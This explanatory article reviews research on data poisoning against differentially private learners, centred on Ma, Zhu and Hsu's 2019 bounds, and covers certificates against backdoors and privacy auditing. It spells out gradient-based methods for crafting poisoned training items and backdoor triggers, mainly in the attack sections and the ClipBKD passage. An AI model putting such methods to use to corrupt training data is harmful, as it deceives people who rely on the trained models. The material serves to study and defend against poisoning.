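# Ma, Zhu and Hsu on data poisoning against differentially private learners

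## The question the paper asks and the attacker it assumes

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker changes, adds or deletes training items so that the finished model serves the attacker's purpose. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical guarantee that no single person's record has much effect on an algorithm's output. Ma, Zhu and Hsu, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, presented *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in 2019. They asked whether a private learner, meaning a learning algorithm that satisfies differential privacy, also resists poisoning. They found that it does when the attacker can poison only a few items, but that the protection weakens as the number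 grows.

### Poisoning as an optimization problem

Xiaojin Zhu came to data poisoning through machine teaching. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, posed the problem of finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm can choose training data in the same way. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, formulated this attack as two nested optimization problems. In the inner problem, the learner fits a model to the data. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the dataset whose fitted model best serves the attack, with a penalty for how much the data is changed.

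One of their examples uses the number of days with ice on Lake Mendota, in the American Midwest, for each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line through the 101 points falls by about 0.1 days a year, a sign of warming. A fictitious attacker wants to hide the trend by making the line flat. If the attacker tries to keep the sum of the absolute changes as small as possible, the best attack moves only the last point. The usual formula for the slope puts that change at roughly 170 extra days of ice in a single year. The best attack spreads small changes over the whole series if the attacker minimizes the sum of the squared changes instead.

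In ordinary line-fitting, a single point can pull the line arbitrarily far. Mei and Zhu suggested that analysts could first inspect the items an optimal attacker would pick, and left defences to later work. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) study a different kind of defence, in which the learner limits in advance how much any item can affect the result, so nobody has to find the bad ones.

### What differential privacy promises

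Let M be a learner that uses random noise, so that the same training set can produce different models on different runs. Let D and D̃ be two training sets that differ by one item, and let S be any set of models. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D̃ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D̃) ∈ S] + δ.

The data are fixed, and the probabilities come only from the learner's noise. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy, or ε-differential privacy.

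Ma and colleagues mostly set ε to 0.1 or 1 in their experiments. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one item can raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to at most about 1.1%, or from 20% to about 22%. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.72, and the same probabilities can rise to about 2.7% and 54%. The first limit is tight, while the second is still useful for rare outcomes but weak for common ones. Researchers have not agreed on a right value for ε. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, found researchers testing algorithms with values from 0.01 to 7, often without giving a reason.

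The second number, δ, allows the pure guarantee to fail with a small probability. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, recommend a δ smaller than one divided by the number of items in the dataset.

Researchers define a difference of "one item" in different ways. Hsu and colleagues compare datasets of the same size in which one record has changed, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, calls *bounded differential privacy*. Abadi and colleagues compare datasets in which one item is present or absent. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out that a change amounts to a deletion plus an addition, so a learner with a pure guarantee of ε under the second definition has the weaker guarantee of 2ε under the first. Ma and colleagues say only that the two datasets differ by one item, and they let the attacker change, add or delete items.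 Anyone who applies their result to a particular system has to check which definition its ε uses, because the difference can halve the number of edits that a given level of protection covers.

### From one person's record to one poisoned item

The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, whatever the reason they differ. For privacy, D̃ is the dataset with one person's record swapped for a dummy, and for poisoning it is the dataset with one item that an attacker has planted. If S is the set of all models the attacker would be happy with, the inequality limits how much more likely the planted item can make such a model, however cleverly the attacker chose the item.

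Differential privacy only limits how much an attacker can gain by poisoning the data. If training on clean data already tends to give a model that suits the attacker, differential privacy does not change that. Hsu and colleagues stress the same point about studies, where differential privacy keeps participation from making harm much more likely but cannot protect participants from harm that would have reached them anyway.

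An earlier paper by Justin Hsu and colleagues already contains the central inequality of Ma, Zhu and Hsu's paper. It assigns a non-negative cost to each output of a private study, such as a higher insurance premium for a smoker, and shows that taking part raises or lowers a person's expected cost by at most a factor of e^ε. Replacing the participant's cost with the attacker's gives the one-item case of the bound that Ma and colleagues prove.

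Others had seen the connection too. *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, a blog post of October 2017, argues that an attacker who controls a single input to a differentially private algorithm cannot do much to its results. Its example is Netflix, with about 500,000 users, 20,000 films and 100 million ratings. An average film then has only 5,000 ratings, so a hostile 1% of users could drown out the honest ones, and differential privacy would not stop them. It would limit an attack in which a single user gives bad ratings to every film but one. The post acknowledges that the argument is weak, because the factor grows to e^(gε) for a group of g users, the attacker chooses g, and a useful algorithm can hardly have ε = 0. Its case for the defence therefore depends on accounts being costly to create.

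Ma and colleagues turned this observation into theorems about the attacker's expected success, then built attacks to test how well the protection holds up. They also distinguish their use of differential privacy from that of Lecuyer and colleagues, who had used it to defend classifiers against inputs doctored at prediction time. That earlier defence needs random noise in every prediction, but noise in training is enough against poisoning, so the finished model can give the same prediction for the same input each time.

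### Three ways to make a learner private

Many standard learners choose the model that minimizes the total loss (a measure of how badly the model fits the training items) plus a regularizer (a penalty on large weights). This procedure is not private for any ε. The same data always give the same model, so if changing one item moves the minimum at all, the probability of getting the old model drops from one to zero. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, analysed the two remedies that Ma and colleagues attack.

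**Output perturbation** trains the model in the ordinary way, then adds a random vector b to the finished weights, large enough to hide the effect of any one item. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that the items have length at most 1, that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) with a slope of at most 1, and that the regularizer is strongly convex. Then changing one of the n items can move the trained weights by at most 2/(nΛ), where Λ is the weight of the regularizer against the average loss. They draw b with a density proportional to exp(−nΛε‖b‖/2). With 1,000 items, ten features and Λ = 0.01, changing one item can move the weights by at most 0.2, while the noise has an average length of 2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1.

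**Objective perturbation** adds the noise earlier. The learner draws a random vector b, adds the term b·θ to the function it will minimize, where θ stands for the model's weights, and outputs the exact minimizer of the sum. The extra term randomly shifts where the minimum lies. The privacy proof also requires the loss to have bounded curvature, but the method lost less accuracy in most of the tests by Chaudhuri and colleagues. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) notes that the traditional guarantee holds only at the exact minimum, which large-scale training does not reach. A later variant, Approximate Minima Perturbation, removes this requirement.

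**DP-SGD** (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) is the method for neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Abadi and colleagues explain that nobody has a tight limit on how far one item can move a finished network, and that noise sized for the worst case would destroy the model. Their method therefore adds noise during training. At each step the learner draws a random sample of items and computes for each one the gradient, the direction in which that item would push the weights. It clips any gradient longer than a threshold C to length C, sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and takes a step. A doctored item like the last year on Lake Mendota could therefore contribute a gradient of length at most C at any step. The method tracks the total privacy loss across steps. With 10,000 steps on samples of 1% of the data, noise of standard deviation 4C and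 δ = 10⁻⁵, the total is ε ≈ 1.26.

Ma and colleagues do not attack DP-SGD, but how widely their result applies depends partly on it, because it is the method used for large models. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google used it to train a language model with one billion parameters from scratch, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and repeated sequences count separately. A poisoner whose text fills five sequences has therefore planted five items, even if the text is a single document. The guarantee also reduced accuracy. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on the trivia test TriviaQA, against 40% for Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that such losses are common with DP-SGD, especially at small ε, and that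 results depend heavily on the choice of C.

### The attacker

The attacker in the 2019 paper knows the whole training set D, the learning algorithm, and the distribution from which the learner draws its noise. The only thing the attacker does not know is the noise vector b that the learner will draw.

Few real attackers know this much. Mei and Zhu had called full knowledge of the algorithm a strong assumption, and Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic but defended it as a way to study the worst case. The assumption doesn't weaken the theorems in the 2019 paper, because differential privacy holds whatever the adversary knows. But the attacks rely on this knowledge, so a less informed attacker should expect to do worse.

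The attacker can make at most k changes to the data set D to produce the poisoned set D̃. Each change can alter an item's features or label, add an item, or delete one. An edit counts as one change regardless of its size. The attacks that Ma and colleagues build only modify existing items. The attacker cannot alter the algorithm, the value of ε or the noise.

Because the learner is random, the attacker cannot aim at one particular model and has to aim at an average. Ma and colleagues give the attacker a cost function C, which assigns each possible model a number, lower being better for the attacker. The attack cost J is its expected value over the noise:

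J(D̃) = E_b[C(M(D̃, b))].

The attacker chooses D̃, within the k permitted changes, to make J as small as possible. This choice comes before the noise is drawn, so even the best poisoned set can fail in the learner's actual run if the noise is unfavorable.

The choice of C expresses what the attacker wants, and Ma and colleagues work with three versions.

- In a *parameter-targeting* attack the attacker has a specific model θ′ in mind and wants the learned model θ to land near it. The cost is half the squared distance, C(θ) = ½‖θ − θ′‖², which is never negative.
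- In a *label-targeting* attack the attacker picks m inputs, gives each the label that the model should predict, and takes the average loss on them, C(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ), where zᵢ is an input with its chosen label. A spammer might list a few messages with the label "not spam". The losses in the paper are non-negative, so this cost is too.
- In a *label-aversion* attack the attacker only wants the model to be wrong. The inputs carry their true labels and the sign flips: C(θ) = −(1/m) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ). This cost is never positive, and it has no floor if the loss can grow without limit.

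A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger. It would fit the label-targeting form, with inputs that contain the trigger as the chosen set, but Ma and colleagues do not try one.

What counts as protection depends on the sign of the cost C. If C is non-negative, the attacker ideally wants J = 0, and a defence has to keep J away from zero. If C is non-positive, the attacker wants J as far below zero as possible, and a defence has to put a lower bound on J.

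## How differential privacy limits a small attack

The main theorem of Ma and colleagues puts a floor under the attack cost. Suppose the learner satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, the cost C is non-negative, and the attacker turns the clean training set D into D̃ by changing at most k items. Then

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D).

Here J(D) is the attacker's cost when the same private learner trains on clean data, so the theorem measures the effect of poisoning on a private learner and does not compare it with an ordinary one. Unless J(D) is zero, attackers cannot reduce their cost to zero, whichever k items they poison.

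### The proof

Take one poisoned item first. Differential privacy limits the probabilities of sets of models, while J is an average, so the proof needs a way to write an average in terms of probabilities. For any non-negative random quantity, the mean equals the area under its tail probabilities:

J(D) = ∫₀^∞ Pr[C(M(D)) > a] da.

If the cost could only be a whole number, this would be the familiar fact that its mean equals the chance that it is at least 1, plus the chance that it is at least 2, and so on.

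Now fix a threshold a, and let S_a be the set of all models whose cost is above a. These are models the attacker does not want. The definition of differential privacy covers every set of models, including this one, and it holds with the two datasets in either order. So

Pr[M(D) ∈ S_a] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D̃) ∈ S_a].

Poisoning one item can reduce the probability of getting a model above the threshold by at most a factor of e^ε. The same factor applies at every threshold, so it comes out of the integral, which gives J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D̃). Dividing by e^ε gives the theorem for k = 1.

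For larger k, the attacker can be treated as changing one item at a time, which gives a chain of datasets from D to D̃. Each change lowers the cost by a factor of at most e^ε, so k changes lower it by a factor of at most e^(kε). This weaker guarantee for k items is called group privacy.

The proof assumes only that the learner is private. It holds whether or not the loss is convex, wherever the noise is added, and whatever the poisoned items look like. The result therefore covers objective perturbation, output perturbation and any other purely private learner.

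For non-positive costs the argument is the same with the roles reversed. The proof looks at the models with a cost below each threshold, which poisoning can make more common by a factor of at most e^ε per item. The result is

J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D).

Both sides of the bound are now zero or negative, so it limits how far below zero the attacker can push the cost. Suppose the average loss on the inputs targeted by a label-aversion attack is 0.2 after clean training. At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned items can raise it to at most 0.54, even if the loss function has no upper limit.

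### How many items an attacker needs

The theorem also implies that an attacker must change at least (1/ε) ln τ items, rounded up, to divide a non-negative cost by τ or multiply a non-positive cost by τ.

At ε = 0.1, an attacker must poison at least 7 items to halve the cost and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth. Poisoning ten items cannot bring the cost below 37% of its value on clean data, but with a hundred items the lower bound drops to 0.005%, which is almost no protection. At ε = 1, the lower bound for a single item is 37%, so one item may be enough to halve the cost. At ε = 2, the upper limit for VaultGemma, the lower bound is 14% for one poisoned sequence and 0.005% for five.

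These are limits on what any attacker could do, and the attacks that Ma and colleagues actually built achieve much less.

The theorem also limits how much an attack can reduce accuracy. Let the cost be minus the share of test items that the model gets wrong, and suppose that a private learner with ε = 0.1 has an average error of 10% on clean data. Ten poisoned items can then raise the average error to at most 27%. With 16 items the limit is just under 50%, and with more than 16 a two-class model might do worse than random guessing.

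The bound depends on the number of poisoned items, not their share of the data, so ten items leave the same floor in a dataset of a thousand as in one of a billion. If an attacker controls a fixed share, the bound therefore weakens as the dataset grows. For example, 1% of a thousand items is 10, but 1% of a million is 10,000, which lowers the floor to e^(−1,000) at ε = 0.1.

A larger dataset does help indirectly, because it lets the defender use a smaller ε without adding more noise. In output perturbation, the average length of the noise is proportional to 1/(nε), where n is the number of items, so with ten times the data the defender can use a tenth of the ε for the same amount of noise. If the defender lowers ε in this way, kε stays constant for an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, and so does the floor. The floor falls if the defender instead keeps ε fixed and uses the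 extra data to improve accuracy.

### When δ is above zero

DP-SGD satisfies only the (ε, δ) form of differential privacy, which adds a term to the proof. At each threshold, the probability on the clean data may exceed e^ε times the probability on the poisoned data by up to δ. Integrating δ over an unbounded range of thresholds gives infinity, which makes the bound useless. Ma and colleagues therefore assume that the size of the cost never exceeds some maximum C̄. The integral then stops at C̄, and the extra term is C̄δ.

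The theorem needs some such bound on the cost. Suppose a learner's expected cost on clean data is 0.5, all of it from one outcome with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a cost of 50,000. A guarantee with δ = 10⁻⁵ allows a single poisoned item to remove that outcome, which reduces the expected cost to zero. In the paper's parameter-targeting attack, the cost is the squared distance to a target model, which has no maximum. The theorem therefore covers this attack on DP-SGD only if the weights have to stay within a bounded region.

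Write c for C̄δ/(e^ε − 1). For costs between 0 and C̄, the theorem is

J(D̃) ≥ max{e^(−kε) · (J(D) + c) − c, 0},

and for costs between −C̄ and 0 it is

J(D̃) ≥ max{e^(kε) · (J(D) − c) + c, −C̄}.

(Readers who check the second half in the preprint will find e^(−kε) in the last lines of the proof. That is a slip, and the theorem as stated has the right sign.)

Unlike the bound for pure differential privacy, the first lower bound reaches zero at a finite number of changed items, k, because δ grows much faster than ε. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) state in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* that k changes turn ε into kε and δ into δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With a maximum cost of 1, a clean cost of 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is zero from 86 items on. At 86 items, δ has grown to 0.52, which is more than the clean cost, so the guarantee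 no longer rules out an attack that reduces the cost to zero.

Little is lost in this example, because a pure guarantee would leave a floor of only 0.00009 at the same point. At ten items the two floors are almost identical. A zero floor means only that the theorem can't rule out an attack with zero cost, not that one exists.

### From an average to a single prediction

A limit on average cost may not protect someone who relies on one particular prediction, because an attacker could flip the model's answer on a single input and barely change its overall accuracy. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023) contrasts differential privacy, which guarantees a global measure such as accuracy, with methods that split up the training data, which guarantee each test prediction separately.

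That is a fair description of how Ma and colleagues use their theorem, but the inequality behind it is not restricted to global measures. Xie and colleagues use it to certify single predictions. Fix one input, and average the model's confidence in each class over the learner's noise. The prediction is the class with the highest average. Under pure differential privacy, k poisoned items can lower the average for the top class, F_A, by a factor of at most e^(kε), and can raise the average for the runner-up, F_B, by at most the same factor. The top class is sure to stay ahead if F_A is more than e^(2kε) times F_B, which means for every k below

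K = (1/2ε) · ln(F_A/F_B).

With δ above zero, the fraction inside the logarithm becomes (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ).

If the averages are 0.9 and 0.05, the prediction is safe against 14 poisoned items at ε = 0.1 but only one at ε = 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, it is safe against two at ε = 0.1 and none at ε = 1.

Xie and colleagues prove this for federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on their own devices and a server combines their updates. The protected "item" can then be a whole user, so k is the number of dishonest users, however much data each holds. These users may tamper with their updates as well as their data. The server must be honest because it clips the updates and adds the noise.

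Xie and colleagues also carried over the lower bound on J, the attacker's cost, and tested both kinds of guarantee on two image datasets and one dataset of tweets. Stronger privacy always raised the lower bound, but moderate privacy certified the most predictions. If the two averages stay fixed, a smaller ε increases K, the number of tolerable items. But the extra noise also brings the averages closer together, which reduces K. For example, if lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.02 changed the averages from 0.9 and 0.05 to 0.35 and 0.30, K would fall from 14 to 3.

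The certificate applies to the prediction averaged over the training noise, and a single trained model reflects only one draw of that noise. Someone who trains one private model and deploys it has the bound on expected cost, but not a certificate for that model's answers. Estimating the averages takes many training runs.

### Certificates for DP-SGD

A single pair (ε, δ) describes DP-SGD only roughly, and multiplying it by k makes the description less precise. Later papers tried to get larger certificates by analysing the algorithm's noise and random sampling directly. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Enhancing the Antidote* guarantees for single predictions that were more than twice as large as earlier ones.

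In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) found and corrected an error in Liu and colleagues' analysis. DP-SGD clips each item's gradient, so one poisoned item can shift the sum of gradients by at most one clipping length. Liu and colleagues applied the same limit to a group of r items, but r items pulling in the same direction can shift the sum by r clipping lengths. The corrected bound therefore divides the noise by r. For example, if the noise is three clipping lengths and ten items are poisoned, the effective noise is 0.3 clipping lengths. Certificates based on the uncorrected bound overstate the protection against more than one poisoned item.

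Saxena and colleagues replace the single (ε, δ) pair with the whole *privacy profile*, a curve that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. They compute this curve directly for the whole group of R items that an attacker adds or removes. The number of these items that land in any one training batch is random, and each one that does shifts the gradient sum by at most one clipping length, which gives an exact worst case for one step. Numerical software then combines the steps into a curve for the full training run. From that curve they get the lowest share of trained models that could vote for the top class after poisoning, and the highest share that could vote for the runner-up. The prediction is certified if the first share is larger. No method that uses only the vote shares and the training settings can certify more.

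Their settings for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, allow a rough estimate of the gain. The noise is three times the clipping length, an average batch holds 128 of the 50,000 images, and training makes eight passes over the data. Saxena and colleagues observe that DP-SGD then behaves much like a simple Gaussian mechanism. Under that approximation, a prediction with 90% of the votes against 10% stays the same after about 26 images are added or removed. The same training run has an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the formula of Xie and colleagues certifies only 7 images from that pair. Much of the weakness of the simple bound therefore comes from the privacy accounting and not from DP-SGD itself.

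Even 26 images are only 0.05% of the training set. The certificate also doesn't cover poison in ImageNet, the large public image collection that the network had already learned from.

Differential privacy compares poorly here with Deep Partition Aggregation, which needs no privacy. This method splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote, so adding or removing one item affects only one vote. With 100 parts, a vote of 90 to 10 withstands 39 such changes. The vote shares are not directly comparable, though, since each of those models is trained on only 1% of the data and may well be less accurate. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) compute limits on all the weights that training could reach under any permitted poisoning, which requires neither noise nor voting.

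Privacy profiles are also easy to combine. A backdoor needs a trigger in the test input as well as poisoned training data, so a certificate for a fixed input isn't enough. Saxena and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the test input, compute a second profile for that noise and combine it with the training profile. The result covers both the poisoned data and the trigger, as long as the trigger is small.

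Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe the 2019 theorem as the start of this line of work and as a certificate for global accuracy. They credit Liu and colleagues with extending certificates to single predictions, although the paper by Xie and colleagues also contains a certificate of that kind. Their own defence trains thousands of models on small random samples of the data, adds noise to the images and takes a vote, without using a private learner.

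They tested it on handwritten 1s and 7s against a backdoor attacker who can alter each poisoned image, and the test image, only slightly. With 2% of the training images poisoned, more than 45% of the test images still had a correct prediction that the attacker provably could not change. An earlier defence, which adds noise to the full training set without sampling, could not certify anything useful once more than 0.5% of the images were poisoned. These percentages are far above the 0.05% estimated for DP-SGD, but the task is much easier and the attacker is weaker, since the guarantee from differential privacy holds whatever the poisoned items are. The size of the permitted change also matters a lot. In tests on all ten digits without a trigger, doubling it removed almost all of the advantage over random sampling alone.

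## How the attacks work and what the experiments found

The lower bound holds against every possible attack, but an attacker cannot use it to work out what to change. Ma and colleagues therefore built attacks, which they believed to be the first aimed specifically at private learners. The attacker has to decide which k items to poison and what to turn them into. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are more than a billion billion ways to choose 10 items out of 317. Their attack first picks k items by a rule of thumb, then alters them by stochastic gradient descent, taking many small steps in the direction that seems to lower the attack cost J.

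The attack changes the features of existing items and, in regression, their numerical labels. After each step, it brings the items back within the permitted range by shrinking any feature vector longer than 1 to length 1 and clipping labels to between −1 and 1. Private learners are usually designed for data within such limits, and an item outside them would be easy to spot.

### Finding the gradient

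To take a step, the attacker needs to know how J changes when a poisoned item moves slightly. J is an average over the learner's noise and is hard to compute exactly, so the attacker estimates its gradient from a single draw. The attacker draws a noise vector b from the learner's distribution, trains the model with it, and computes the gradient of the cost C for that model. The average of these gradients over b is the gradient of J.

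The model is itself the solution of an optimization problem, so there is usually no explicit formula for how it depends on an item. Ma and colleagues get around this by differentiating the condition that the solution must satisfy. Take logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes, with labels y of +1 or −1. Under objective perturbation the learner minimizes

Σ log(1 + exp(−yⱼ θ·xⱼ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + b·θ.

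At the minimum, the slope with respect to θ is zero. Writing sⱼ for exp(yⱼ θ·xⱼ), this means

λθ − Σ yⱼxⱼ/(1 + sⱼ) + b = 0.

Call the left side f. If the attacker nudges item xᵢ, the learner settles on a new θ at which f is zero again. The change in f caused by xᵢ and the change caused by θ must therefore cancel, which gives

∂θ/∂xᵢ = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ).

The parameter-targeting cost, ½‖θ − θ′‖², has the gradient θ − θ′ with respect to θ, so the chain rule gives the gradient for item xᵢ:

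[yᵢ/(1 + sᵢ) · I − sᵢ/(1 + sᵢ)² · θxᵢᵀ] · H⁻¹ · (θ − θ′),

where H = λI + Σ sⱼ/(1 + sⱼ)² · xⱼxⱼᵀ and I is the identity matrix.

The last factor, θ − θ′, is the difference between the current model and the target. H is the curvature of the function that the learner minimizes, and the greater the curvature, the less any item can move the minimum. The bracket measures the influence of item i. In it, 1/(1 + sᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for that item, so an item that the model already classifies correctly with confidence has little influence. The noise b does not appear in the formula, but it affects the result because θ depends on it.

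The attack on logistic regression does not change the labels. This does not limit the attacker, because the model has no intercept and the loss depends only on the product of y and x, so negating an item's x has the same effect as flipping its label.

For ridge regression, which fits a line with a penalty on large weights, the derivation is similar and also gives a gradient for each label. The learner must keep the length of its weight vector within a fixed limit, which adds a multiplier to the optimality condition. Ma and colleagues hold that multiplier constant when they differentiate, so their gradient is exact only while the weights stay inside the limit. For output perturbation, the attacker differentiates the ordinary model and adds the noise afterwards.

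### Four versions of the attack

The attacker can run this descent against the private learner itself, drawing a new b at each step. A simpler option is to set b to zero, which removes the randomness, and attack the ordinary learner as a stand-in. Ma and colleagues call the first option DPV (differentially private victim) and the second SV (surrogate victim), and they test both against the private learner.

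There are also two ways to choose the k items. *Shallow* selection computes the gradient for every clean item, averaged over 1,000 noise draws if the target is the private learner, and takes the k items with the largest gradients. Moving these items slightly helps the attack most at first, but other items may help more in the end. *Deep* selection first solves an easier problem in which the attacker may move every item, with a small penalty on the squared distance moved. It then takes the k items that moved furthest.

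The combinations give four attacks: shallow-SV, shallow-DPV, deep-SV and deep-DPV. Deep-DPV was generally the most effective in the experiments.

### Experiments on synthetic data

The first test is a simple one with 21 points on a line, negative on the left and positive on the right. The learner is logistic regression under objective perturbation with ε = 0.1 and λ = 10. An attacker who can move any of the points and wants the model to be wrong ends up swapping the two groups, and the learned weight changes sign.

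The main synthetic dataset has 317 points in a disc, with a diagonal line between the two classes. The attacker's evaluation set has 317 points with a vertical dividing line instead. Ma and colleagues used the same learner and tried all three goals, running deep-DPV for 5,000 steps. They estimated each attack cost by training the private learner repeatedly with new noise. Lower numbers are better for the attacker:

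| Goal | Cost with 10 items poisoned | Cost with all 317 open to change |
|---|---|---|
| Label aversion | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Label targeting | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Parameter targeting | 3.43 | 1.20 |

Ten items are about 3% of the data, and Ma and colleagues judged them too few to reduce the cost significantly. They also ran all four attacks with k from 20 to 100, and the costs fell as k grew. The label-targeting numbers are easy to misread because a model trained on clean data already gives most of the points the label that the attacker wants. The diagonal line agrees with the vertical one on three quarters of the disc.

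The parameter-targeting run shows why attacking the private learner directly can work better than ignoring its noise. The target model was (2.6, 0), which is what ordinary logistic regression learns from the evaluation set, so an attacker who ignored the noise could hit the target exactly by replacing the training data with the evaluation set. Against the private learner, that dataset has an attack cost of 2.12. Deep-DPV found data with a cost of only 1.08 (the paper gives 1.20 for the same setting elsewhere), although the ordinary learner gets (2.21, 0.04) from them, slightly off target. The poisoned data make the learner less sensitive to its own noise, which more than makes up for the small miss.

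### Experiments on patients and wines

The next dataset describes 310 orthopaedic patients by six features of the spine, and the task is to tell abnormal spines from normal ones. The learner is again private logistic regression with ε = 0.1. The attacker picks an abnormal patient at random, finds the ten most similar abnormal patients, and tries to make the model classify those ten as normal.

For a single patient, the loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, exactly when the model predicts the attacker's label. Ma and colleagues therefore count the attack as successful when J is below 0.69, which it was under both objective and output perturbation. This result is weaker than it may seem, because J is an average over ten patients and many noise draws. A few very confident errors can bring it below 0.69 even if the model classifies most of the patients correctly in most runs. A misclassification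 rate would have been more informative, but they do not report one.

The last dataset has 1,598 red wines with 11 chemical features and a quality score. The learner is private ridge regression with ε = 1, and the attacker wants it to give one of the worst wines the highest score. Poisoning 100 wines, or 6.3% of the data, reduced the cost considerably under both kinds of perturbation. This is consistent with the theorem, whose lower bound at ε = 1 and k = 100 is e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the clean cost.

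Ma and colleagues also returned to the 317 points, fixed k at 100 and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5. The attack cost fell towards the lower bound, as one would expect, since a larger ε means weaker privacy and easier attacks. (Both the preprint and the conference version have "smaller ε" in a parenthesis at this point, which is a slip.)

This doesn't show that the bound becomes accurate. With 100 poisoned items, the lower bound on a non-negative cost is already close to zero at ε = 0.1, so any falling cost gets closer to it. A larger ε also means less noise, which by itself can bring the model closer to the attacker's target. Only a comparison with the clean cost at each ε would separate the effect of less noise from that of the poison.

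### Why the attacks fall short of the bound

In all the experiments, the attacks did much less damage than the theorem allows. With all 317 points open to change, the lower bound for label targeting is practically zero, but the attack only got down to 0.32. Ma and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the bound uses only the definition of differential privacy, so an analysis of a particular learner might give a higher bound. The other is that the attacks are not good enough, since gradient descent can stop at a local optimum.

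The general bound cannot be improved for all private learners at once, because an artificial learner meets it exactly. This learner counts the training items that carry a certain mark. If there are c of them, it outputs a model with attacker cost 1 with probability ½e^(−cε), and otherwise a model with attacker cost 0. It satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, and an attacker who adds the mark to k items in an unmarked dataset multiplies the expected cost by exactly e^(−kε). Any higher lower bound must therefore depend on specific properties of the learner.

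Output perturbation gives a simple example. Let w be the ordinary model trained on the poisoned data. The learner outputs w + b, where the noise b has mean zero and does not depend on the data. For a parameter-targeting attack,

J(D̃) = ½E‖w + b − θ′‖² = ½‖w − θ′‖² + ½E‖b‖².

The cross term (w − θ′)·E[b] vanishes because b has mean zero. The attacker controls only w, so the cost cannot fall below ½E‖b‖², even if every item is poisoned.

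This floor can be far above the general bound. Ma and colleagues attacked only objective perturbation on the 317 points, but suppose the learner used output perturbation instead, with the noise of Chaudhuri and colleagues and the same ε = 0.1 and λ = 10. The expected squared length of b would be 24, which puts the floor at 12. Ordinary training on the clean data gives the model (1.86, 1.85), whose distance from the target adds about 2, so the cost starts at about 14. No attack could reduce it by more than about 14%. The general bound falls below 12 with two poisoned items and is about 0.0006 with 100.

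The noise that protects the learner also makes it much less accurate. The noise has an average length of 4, while the clean model has a length of only 2.6, so the learner usually ends up far from the clean model as well as from the attacker's.

The same calculation shows that, for this goal, an attacker loses nothing by ignoring the noise, because the noise only adds a constant to the quantity the attacker minimizes. This also holds for the wine experiment under output perturbation, where that quantity is the squared error on one wine x* and cannot fall below ½E[(x*·b)²]. Objective perturbation has no such simple lower bound, because the poisoned data can change how far a given b moves the minimum of the training objective.

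### Using poisoning to measure privacy

The guarantee also implies that if a few poisoned items change the probability of some outcome a lot, ε cannot be small. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) use this implication to test private learners in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, and credit Ma, Zhu and Hsu with the link between poisoning and privacy.

An auditor trains the learner many times on clean data and many times on data with k poisoned items, and counts how often some chosen outcome occurs. If the probabilities are p₁ and p₀, with p₀ the larger, then under pure differential privacy

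ε ≥ (1/k) · ln(p₀/p₁).

For example, if one poisoned item raises the probability of an outcome from 10% to 40%, ε is at least 1.39. The outcome can be any detectable change in the model, harmful or not, so an audit can come close to ε even where no attack on J comes close to its bound.

Jagielski and colleagues audited DP-SGD and found that existing poisoning attacks hardly worked. Using a standard backdoor, with a white square in the corner of an image as its trigger, they measured an ε of at most 0.11 on a set of clothing images, even when they added no noise. The backdoor did poorly because it relies on items with large gradients, which DP-SGD clips. Their own attack, ClipBKD, places the poisoned item in the direction in which the training data vary least. Ordinary items change the model very little in that direction, so the poisoned item's gradient stands out even after clipping.

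ClipBKD showed that the true ε was at least 0.46 for a small neural network trained on shopping records with a proven ε of 4. An earlier method, based on guessing which items were in the training set, gave a lower bound of only 0.04. Most of ClipBKD's lower bounds were within a factor of about 12 of the proven value. The number of training runs also limits what an audit can show. With 500 runs on each dataset and 99% confidence, even an attack that the auditor can detect every time proves only that ε is at least 4.54.

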